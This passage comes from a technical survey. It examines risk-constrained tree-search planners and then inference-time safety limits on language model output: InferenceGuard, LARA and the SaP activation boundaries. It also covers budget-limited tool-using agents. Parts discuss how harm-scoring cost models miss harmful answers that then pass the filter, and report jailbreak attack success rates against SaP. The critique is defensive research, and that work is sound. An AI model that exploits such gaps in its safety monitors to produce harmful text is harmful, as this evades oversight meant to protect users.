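The tolerance is also looser than it looks, because the proof divides the total cost by the number of steps. For a run of 20 steps, a tolerance of 0.1 per step is a tolerance of 2 in total cost. Reducing it to 0.1 in total cost multiplies the bound by 20², to about 59 million. The proof also sets the number of simulated runs equal to the number of steps in a run, although the steps of one run do not give independent samples of its total cost.

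### Whether the proof covers the executed policy

The theorem assumes that the estimated CVaR is already within the limit. CVaR-MCTS penalises estimates above the limit but does not rule them out, and its pseudocode does not specify how to choose an action when the search ends. The proof also assumes independent samples, as do the sample bounds for constrained MDPs, but a tree search does not provide them.

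The budget update is a more serious problem. Suppose a mission has ten steps that each cost 1, and the limit is 10. After the first step, a budget of 9 should remain for the other nine steps. But the update subtracts Ĉ(s,a), which covers all the future cost, and leaves 10 − 10 = 0. If the search repeats this subtraction at the same node after every simulation, as the pseudocode suggests, the budget soon falls far below zero and λₛ keeps rising.

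The proof of the reward bound describes a different rule, in which the budget depends only on the cost incurred so far. This rule would fix the ten-step example, but it would not guarantee the limit for a planner that searches again after each step. If chance leads to one of two branches, the planner could use the plan that always costs 10 in one branch and the gamble in the other. Each plan meets a limit of 10 from its branch onwards, but the CVaR over all missions is 14.5. This is a form of Haviv's difficulty, and the theorem does not address it.

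### The added margin in W-MCTS

The second algorithm, W-MCTS, adds a margin for sampling error. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving 1% of the probability from a cost of 0 to a cost of 1 is a distance of 0.01. At level 0.9, this can raise the CVaR by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. In general, the CVaR changes by at most 1/(1−α) times the distance, so W-MCTS replaces the estimate by

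Ĉ(s,a) + ( 1/(1−α) ) × ε₀/√N(s).

The constant ε₀ sets the size of the margin, which shrinks as visits accumulate. According to the theorem, if the enlarged estimate is within the limit, the true CVaR is too, with probability at least

1 − 2/T² − 2exp(−2ε₀²),

where T is the number of simulations. For 95% confidence, ε₀ has to be about 1.36 even when T is large. At level 0.9, the margin is then 1.36 after 100 visits, more than the whole range of costs, and falls to 0.1 after about 18,400. If ε₀ is below 0.59, the stated probability is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

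As written, the margin may have no effect on the search. It depends on visits to the state, so it is the same for every action there and cancels when the search compares them. It could affect the search if the multiplier update also included it, or if the program counted visits to each action, as in part of the proof.

### Hazard and driving tests

An agent had to cross a grid world from one corner to the other in at most 25 steps, with a cost of 1 for each hazard square. Both new searches brought the CVaR at level 0.9 below the limit within 2,000 episodes, but ordinary tree search never did.

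The larger experiment used a driving simulator with four kinds of road, 20 steps per run and 30 runs per planner. A crash had a cost of 1, and smaller faults had lower costs. Planners received reward for speed and for staying in lane. The table gives the results for two of the roads.

| Planner | Highway: reward | Highway: average cost | Highway: CVaR | Intersection: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 | 0.270 |
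| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 | 0.332 |
| Risk-Averse MCTS | 0.666 | 0.313 | 0.417 | 0.453 |
| C-MCTS | 0.535 | 0.448 | 0.563 | 0.593 |
| Ordinary tree search | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 | 0.724 |

W-MCTS had the highest reward and the lowest CVaR on all four roads. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 for a whole run. If the CVaR figures are averages per step, even W-MCTS exceeded the limit on every road. If they are totals, even ordinary tree search was far below the limit.

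Reward and safety also barely conflict in these tests. For every planner and road, average reward and average cost add up to between 0.98 and 1.00, so lowering the cost raises the reward by nearly the same amount. A search that considers only reward should therefore have done well, and its poor score suggests that it was far from finding its best plan. The experiment does not show how the new searches behave when safety requires giving up reward.

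### Entropic risk

Three approaches from 2026 build risk into the objective and set no limit. Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*, minimise the entropic risk of total cost,

ERM_β(Z) = (1/β) ln E[ exp(βZ) ].

A β near zero gives the expected cost, and a larger β gives more weight to high costs. The certain cost of 1 has an entropic risk of 1 for every β, while the gamble's is 1.7 at β = 0.01, 18 at β = 0.05 and 54 at β = 0.1.

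Unlike CVaR, entropic risk of the total can be computed step by step, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. The Bellman equation at step h is

Vₕ(s) = minₐ ERM_βγʰ( cₕ(s,a) + γVₕ₊₁(s′) ),

where discounting reduces β at later steps. The search stores the sampled total costs of each action, computes their entropic risk and subtracts an exploration bonus of the polynomial kind that Shah and colleagues had used. It then picks the action with the lowest result.

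Santos and colleagues proved that the estimate at the root converges to the optimal entropic risk, including in problems with random transitions. With the best settings, the error after n simulations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In their analysis of a single decision, the bound contains a factor exp(2βR) for costs between −R and R. With R = 1, this factor is about 7 at β = 1 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 25, so the bound is of little use for strongly risk-averse searches.

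In two small problems, the search matched the exact solution in 18 of 19 settings. A third test simulated a robot that packs groceries into as few bags as possible without crushing or spilling them. Over 500 episodes, accidents fell from 40 at β = 1 to 7 at β = 25. An older method that Santos and colleagues had adapted to entropic risk had 40 accidents at β = 1 and 5 at β = 25. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error.

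### Risk in the current belief

Pariente and Indelman apply CVaR to uncertainty about the current state. For a belief b and action a, their cost is the CVaR of c(x,a), where x is distributed according to b. The planner minimises the expected sum of these costs.

After the rover's camera reports "firm", the average risk of crossing the gap is 0.026, but the ground still has a 0.053 probability of being loose, in which case half of all crossings fail. Over the worst 10% of the belief, the risk is 0.053 × 0.5/0.1, or about 0.26. If the ground were known to be loose, both measures would be 0.5, because no uncertainty about the state would remain. In their tests, however, Pariente and Indelman also made the penalties random, so the tail reflected chance in the penalties as well as uncertainty about the state.

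Any planner for expected cost can use this criterion by changing only the cost calculation. Given a set of particles, the planner computes the CVaR of each step exactly, so the sampling error of its search does not depend on the size of the tail. Approximating the true belief with particles does introduce a factor of 1/q into the error bound, where q is the tail fraction, but only once. With nested CVaR, this factor compounds at each step, reaching 10¹⁰ after ten steps when q = 0.1. The theorems cover sparse sampling and the evaluation of fixed policies, but not the tree searches that Pariente and Indelman tested.

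The tests used a worst fraction of 10%, 200 particles, four seconds per move and 500 episodes. The table gives the average number of dangerous events per episode for three versions of POMCPOW.

| Problem | Expected cost | Nested CVaR | CVaR of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, obstacle hits | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Pushing an object, collisions | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 |
| Laser tag, steps in danger | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
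| Pac-Man, ghost collisions | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

In laser tag, the dangerous areas gave a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −90 with probability 0.1. The expected reward was zero, so the ordinary planner gained nothing by avoiding them. In the pushing task, the goal required moving an object close to an obstacle, so caution made it harder to reach. The per-step version reached it in 33% of episodes, compared with 64% for expected cost and 71% for nested CVaR.

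Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that their criterion does not control the tail of the total return and may underestimate it when bad steps tend to occur together. They report that their planners had the best tails on every problem, but this is inconsistent with their figures. On LightDark, the worst 10% of episodes averaged −76.6 with nested CVaR and −86.2 with the per-step version of the same planner. On Pac-Man, the averages were −41.6 and −45.5.

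### Storing whole distributions

A tree that stores only average returns cannot distinguish a certain return of 5 from an even chance of 10 or nothing. In *Beyond Expected Values*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead store a distribution of returns for each action. Their CATSO algorithm counts returns in fixed bins, while their PATSO algorithm stores the returns themselves and merges the closest pair when it runs out of space.

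To select an action, both algorithms randomly draw a plausible return distribution for each action, based on the samples so far. They compute each distribution's CVaR, here the average of its lowest fraction of returns, add an exploration bonus and choose the action with the highest score. Each state passes only one number up the tree, the average of its actions' CVaRs weighted by visits. The search therefore maximises nested CVaR.

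For the rover, this criterion can select the coast, which no fixed penalty did. Suppose a lost rover earns nothing and all successful crossings of a route earn the same. The average rewards over the worst outcomes are:

| Worst fraction | Safe | Coast | Gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3.75 | 0 | Safe |
| 15% | 4 | 4.58 | 3.70 | Coast |
| 20% | 4 | 5.00 | 5.56 | Gap |

Trinh and colleagues proved that the error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from errors caused by the bins or by merging. The proof covers trees of fixed depth with finitely many outcomes per action and a single best action in each state.

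The tests covered five problems in which the action with the best average outcome also risks very bad ones, including a betting game and a maze with a guarded short cut. CATSO and PATSO generally had better averages over the worst outcomes, and fewer disasters, than searches that store single values. Those searches ignored risk, so the tests do not show how the new algorithms compare with CVaR-MCTS. The evaluation also used static CVaR, although the algorithms optimise nested CVaR.

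### Stating a safety requirement

| Method | What it optimises | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS | Expected reward | A limit on the static CVaR of total cost, and its level |
| Entropic tree search | Entropic risk of total cost | The weight β on high costs |
| Per-step CVaR | Expected sum of each step's CVaR | The worst fraction of the belief |
| CATSO and PATSO | Nested CVaR of reward | The worst fraction at each step |

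Only CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS let the user set a requirement such as "the average cost of the worst 10% of missions must be at most 4", but their proofs do not establish that the executed policy meets it. The other methods have clearer convergence results, but for objectives that do not specify how much harm is permitted.

Entropic risk does imply a limit on the probability of a high cost, since

P(Z ≥ z) ≤ exp( −β(z − ERM_β(Z)) ).

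If a policy has an entropic risk of 0.3 at β = 25, its cost reaches 0.5 with probability at most exp(−5), or about 0.7%. The search minimises entropic risk but does not guarantee any particular value, so the user learns the bound for the chosen policy only after planning.

The rover's operators would face a similar problem with CATSO. With a worst fraction of 15%, CATSO selects the coast, whose risk of 0.04 meets their limit of 0.05, but with 20% it selects the gap, whose risk is twice the limit. The operators couldn't derive the right fraction from the limit, so they would have to try several and estimate the failure probability of each resulting policy.

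## Safety limits on language models' output, 2025 to 2026

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each token affects what can follow, so writing an answer is a sequence of choices. Since 2025, several research groups have treated this process as a constrained MDP to limit harmful output without retraining the model. Their programs sample possible continuations and score them, much as a tree search does, but another neural network usually scores the harm.

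### Text as a constrained MDP

In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) define the MDP formally. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and an action is the next token. The language model is the policy, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. The process ends when the model generates an end-of-text token.

Most of the methods below score an answer's helpfulness with a reward model, a neural network trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A cost model, trained on similar judgements about harm, supplies the cost.

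Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the policy's choice of tokens. The program can also examine a complete answer before anyone sees it, whereas a rover has to make a crossing to find out whether it succeeds. However, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens.

The cost is also a network's estimate of how harmful an answer is, which can be wrong, rather than a fact such as the loss of a rover. A limit on this cost restricts only the harm that the cost model detects.

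### A budget for every answer

A limit on average cost allows a very harmful answer if enough harmless ones offset it. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead require the total cost of every answer to stay within the limit d with probability one, or "almost surely". Their program, InferenceGuard, adds the remaining budget z to the state. The budget starts at d, and a token with cost c changes it to

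z′ = (z − c)/γ.

Stocco and colleagues used the same update in their tree search. The text so far determines the budget, but storing the budget avoids scoring the whole text again.

The answer keeps its ordinary reward as long as the remaining budget z is positive, and gets an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP without a multiplier. If a policy exceeded the budget with any positive probability, its expected penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite expected penalty stays within the budget with probability one.

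Such a limit is less restrictive for text than for the rover, because a model can usually refuse to answer. It also stays consistent when the program replans partway through, as does the sample-path constraint that Haviv preferred.

The theorem assumes that costs are never negative and that some policy achieves a finite expected penalty. It also requires the language model's internal state to contain everything needed to predict costs and later states. In practice, InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty and searches as follows:

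1. It samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the unmodified language model.
2. It scores each continuation by its estimated reward, or gives it the penalty if the budget has run out.
3. If every continuation has exceeded the budget, it samples once more and blocks the tokens that the failed attempts used at the same positions.
4. It keeps the best quarter and extends them in the same way until the answers are complete. It then returns the one with the best score.

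One version adds a critic, a network that predicts whether a partial answer will stay within the budget once the model finishes it. Like the safety critic in C-MCTS, it learns from complete runs, in this case five sampled answers to each training prompt. The search penalises a partial answer unless the critic predicts a more than 50% chance that it will stay within the budget.

### Measured safety and the cost model

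Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on a dataset of prompts about safety, with a cost limit of 10. They used Alpaca-7B, which has had no safety training, and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3. The table gives the average reward and the share of answers within the limit. "Budget" means the method tracks the remaining budget, and "multiplier" means it ranks answers by reward minus five times the cost.

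| Method | Alpaca: reward | Alpaca: within limit | Beaver: reward | Beaver: within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 6.15 | 29.5% | 5.83 | 75.9% |
| Best of 200 answers, multiplier | 5.25 | 54.2% | 6.61 | 85.8% |
| Best of 200 answers, budget | 7.51 | 60.1% | 9.01 | 97.8% |
| Stepwise search, budget | 8.29 | 58.9% | 10.31 | 97.4% |
| InferenceGuard | 7.08 | 88.1% | 10.26 | 99.7% |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | 91.0% | 10.27 | 100% |

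The stepwise search keeps the best partial answers, as InferenceGuard does, but does not sample again after a failure. InferenceGuard's second attempt, with blocked tokens, therefore probably accounts for most of its advantage on Alpaca. With the search and the critic, Alpaca took 71 seconds to produce an answer, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

The results also show that limiting the average cost is different from limiting the cost of every answer. Picking the best of 500 Alpaca answers with the multiplier gave an average cost of −1.27, lower than the −0.63 of InferenceGuard without the critic. But only 52% of the answers picked with the multiplier were within the limit, compared with 88% of InferenceGuard's. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Ji and colleagues mostly fixed the multiplier at 5 instead of fitting it to the limit.

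Nine per cent of Alpaca's answers still exceeded the limit. The theorem guarantees zero violations for the optimal policy, but the search chooses from a finite sample. If both attempts produce only continuations that exceed the limit, the search keeps some of them anyway. Replacing any such answer with a fixed refusal would bring the rate to zero, provided that the cost model scores the refusal as harmless.

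The negative average costs point to another difference between theory and practice. Harmless text can restore the budget that harmful text has used, unless the program sets negative scores to zero before adding them.

Another problem is that the same cost model guides the search and grades the results. A score of 100% means that the cost model classified every answer as acceptable, which is what the search selects for. Suppose 90% of a model's answers to a malicious prompt are harmful, and the cost model classifies both harmful and harmless answers correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 sampled answers, 9 of the 10 harmless ones and 9 of the 90 harmful ones pass. Half the answers that pass are therefore harmful, even though the cost model scores all of them within the limit.

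Choosing the most helpful answer among those that pass could make this worse, because an answer that complies with a malicious request may score higher than a refusal. Drawing more samples reduces the chance of finding no acceptable answer, but a harmful answer that the cost model accepts will still pass. The guarantee therefore applies to the cost model's scores, and its value depends on how well those scores match the actual harm of the answers the search selects.

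### One multiplier for all prompts

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to a limit on average cost. Its method, LARA, fits a single multiplier λ in advance and then ranks answers by r − λc, where r is the reward model's score and c is the cost model's.

The method starts from a constrained problem that also discourages large changes to the language model. If π₀ is the original model and π the new policy, the problem is to

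maximise E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) subject to E[c] ≤ d.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and β sets its weight. For a fixed λ, the optimal policy gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − λc(x,y))/β ).

With the KL term, this policy changes smoothly as λ changes, so the rover no longer jumps between routes at λ = 60. Suppose the rover's original policy takes each route a third of the time, and β = 1. At λ = 58.7, the new policy takes the safe route 35% of the time, the coast 25% and the gap 40%. Its risk is 0.05, exactly the limit, and its expected reward is 6.90, slightly less than the 7 from the coin toss.

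To fit λ, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Since the policy only reweights the original model's answers, they could use the same sample to estimate the average cost for any λ. This cost falls as λ rises, so a binary search finds the value that meets the limit. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and used the 97.5th percentile of the results, for some protection against unrepresentative prompts. This took about two minutes.

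They also proved a bound on the error in λ, but it is very loose. If rewards, costs and λ are all at most 1 in size and β = 1, the part of the bound that comes from sampling answers falls below 0.1 only with about 240 million answers per prompt. The evidence that 20 answers per prompt are enough comes from the experiments.

The main experiments used two language models with three billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The simplest way to apply LARA is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and returns the one with the highest r − λc. The table gives results for Llama with N = 20.

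| Cost limit | Fitted λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

The average cost met every achievable limit, usually with about 0.13 to spare. The theory does not guarantee this result for a given N, because best-of-N always takes the top answer, whereas the optimal policy draws one with the exponential weights. The multiplier λ rises steeply near the lowest achievable cost, because reducing the cost a little further means giving up a lot of reward. No multiplier can reach −5, since LARA can only choose among answers the original model already produces.

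These limits are harder to interpret than the rover's 0.05. The cost model learned from comparisons between answers, which determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies. Chittepu and colleagues set the limit at −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because the two models started from different average costs. Neither limit is a cap on the number of harmful answers. Each limit also applies to the average over prompts, so very low costs on harmless questions can offset a harmful answer to a malicious question.

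### Scoring whole answers or single tokens

LARA can also adjust the probability of each token as the model generates it. This requires scoring unfinished answers, and an exact score would have to account for every possible continuation. Existing methods approximate this score, so the fitted λ no longer guarantees the average cost, even in theory.

Chittepu and colleagues compared best-of-N with three token-level methods, using Llama on 1,024 test prompts. ARGS scores partial answers with a reward model trained only on complete ones. PARGS trains on partial answers but gives each the same label as the complete answer, even if the harmful part comes later. CD-Q trains a network to predict the final score from a partial answer, so it is the closest to the critics used in tree search.

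Two separate networks scored the answers for helpfulness and harm. By these scores, best-of-N with the fitted λ had the best trade-off among the methods that do not retrain the model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a training method, and about as harmless. All three token-level methods were less helpful than the original model, but also less harmful. Safe RLHF, which trains the language model under a cost limit, had the best trade-off overall.

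GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, also ranked Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of best-of-N hardly changed whether λ was zero, at the fitted value or above it. CD-Q did much better than under the other judges. Chittepu and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-mini tends to rate overall quality rather than helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised networks.

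This explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the specialised networks are right. They come from the research group that produced the data for LARA's own reward and cost models, so they may share some of the same errors. The test is stronger than InferenceGuard's because it uses separate judges. But given the disagreement, it is unclear how much actual harm the multiplier prevents, and people would have to rate the answers to find out.

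### Boundaries in the model's internal state

Chen and colleagues do without a separate cost model. Their method, SaP (Safety Polytope), looks for unsafe text in the language model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing a text. From texts labelled safe or unsafe, SaP learns a set of K boundaries. If f is a vector of features computed from the activations, the text counts as safe when

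φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k from 1 to K,

where the vector φₖ and the threshold ξₖ define one boundary. Together the boundaries enclose a region called a polytope. Before each new token, SaP checks whether the current activations lie inside. If they do not, it looks for the smallest change that brings them back, much as the safety filter of Vahs and colleagues corrects a robot's movement.

The idea comes from a result showing that, in constrained MDPs, demonstrations of safe behaviour are enough to construct a region that contains only safe policies. SaP learns its boundaries as a classifier, so they lack this guarantee. The boundaries classified 91% of test examples correctly for Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B, and 84% for Qwen2-1.5B.

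Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine kinds of attack, which use prompts designed to make the model produce harmful text. They had trained SaP on examples of only the three most effective kinds. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% for Llama2, from 55.8% to 3.3% for Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% for Qwen2. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. An ordinary neural network classified the examples more accurately than SaP but gave less protection when used to steer the activations, so accuracy on labelled text is not a reliable measure of safety.

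SaP made the output incoherent under many attacks, especially on Ministral. An incoherent answer can count as a successful defence even though it is useless. Chen and colleagues also note that their method lacks a rigorous theory. Existing results on how many examples are needed to learn a polytope rely on assumptions that are hard to check for a language model.

### Agents with spending limits

A language model agent can call external tools, such as a search engine or a paid database. If the limit is on money, the cost of each call is a known price rather than a learned judgement. A program can enforce this limit exactly by blocking any call that costs more than the remaining budget. The difficulty is finishing the task within the budget.

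In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) considered tree searches such as POMCP and CC-POMCP too slow for planning tool calls within a budget, because an agent can word a call in countless ways and each simulated step requires a language model. Their simplest planner, the Monte Carlo Oracle, checks each proposed call with one simulated continuation. A small language model imitates the tools' responses while the agent carries on until it reaches an answer. If the total price is within the remaining budget, the planner allows the call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and shows the agent the simulated steps that would have cost too much.

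Liu and colleagues warn that one lucky simulation can hide a budget overrun. For example, an agent with 30 dollars left may need a search that costs 10 and works half the time, followed by a report that costs 20. If the first search fails, the agent can't afford both a second search and the report. A single simulation approves this plan half the time, and if the agent proposes it again after a rejection, a second simulation may approve it. The same kind of check would let the rover cross the gap nine times out of ten.

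The planner still never exceeds the budget, because the simulated total includes the price of the proposed call. But a lucky simulation may cause the agent to run out of money before it has an answer.

Their main planner, INTENT, simulates a continuation in which every call succeeds. A separate network estimates the probability ρ that each call really gives the agent what it needs. If the agent repeats a call until it works, the expected cost is the price divided by ρ, so INTENT allows the next call if it is affordable and

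w × (sum of price/ρ over the planned calls) ≤ remaining budget.

The weight w sets how cautious the planner is. In the example, the sum is 10/0.5 + 20/1 = 40, so a weight of 1 would block the search. Liu and colleagues used 0.5, which allows the search every time. With this weight, the planner accepts plans whose estimated cost is up to twice the remaining budget. INTENT also allows a blocked call if the agent immediately proposes it again and can afford it.

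The test had 765 tasks, each with a budget of 50, and random prices between 5 and 50 per call. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within the budget.

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without price information | 34.5% | 19.1% | 24.7% | 18.1% |
| Agent with prices in its prompt | 67.2% | 30.9% | 87.6% | 48.5% |
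| Search that drops unaffordable calls | 100% | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% |
| Monte Carlo Oracle | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 71.4% |
| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% |

Telling the agent the prices did not keep it within the budget, but every method that blocked calls it could not afford did. Also looking ahead increased the number of tasks solved. INTENT's advantage depended on good probability estimates. When Liu and colleagues assumed that every call would work, GPT-4.1 mini solved 59.3% of the tasks, about as many as with the Monte Carlo Oracle.

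*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a search tree to decide how an agent should allocate a limited number of tool calls and tokens. The remaining amounts are part of the state. At each step, the planner expands a node with probability proportional to V^(1/ρ), where V is the node's estimated value and ρ is now the remaining share of whichever resource is closer to running out. A node of value 0.8 is twice as likely to be chosen as one of value 0.4 when the full budget remains, and 16 times as likely when a quarter remains. The search therefore explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branch later.

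With GPT-OSS-20B and at most five tool calls, the planner answered 33.8% of questions exactly right on four sets of questions that require several searches. A majority vote over separate attempts scored 19.4% with five calls and 33.4% with 20. The tree alone did not produce this gain, since a tree search that chose nodes at random scored 21.5% with a budget of ten calls, less than the 26.8% for separate attempts.

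Li and colleagues also proved that, with a large enough budget, the search finds an answer with any desired probability below one. The bound is far from practical. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 3.3 million expansions when values range from 0.1 to 1, the search has 20 nodes to choose from, the exponent reaches 4, and the best path has five steps.

The theorem assumes that each step on some path raises the estimated value by a minimum amount. The search produces an answer once the value passes a threshold. The same language model proposes the steps and estimates the value. Language models tend to overestimate the quality of their own work, so Li and colleagues have the model estimate the progress made in the latest step instead of giving an overall score. If the model still overestimates its progress, the search passes the threshold sooner, and the theorem holds even when the answer is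 wrong.
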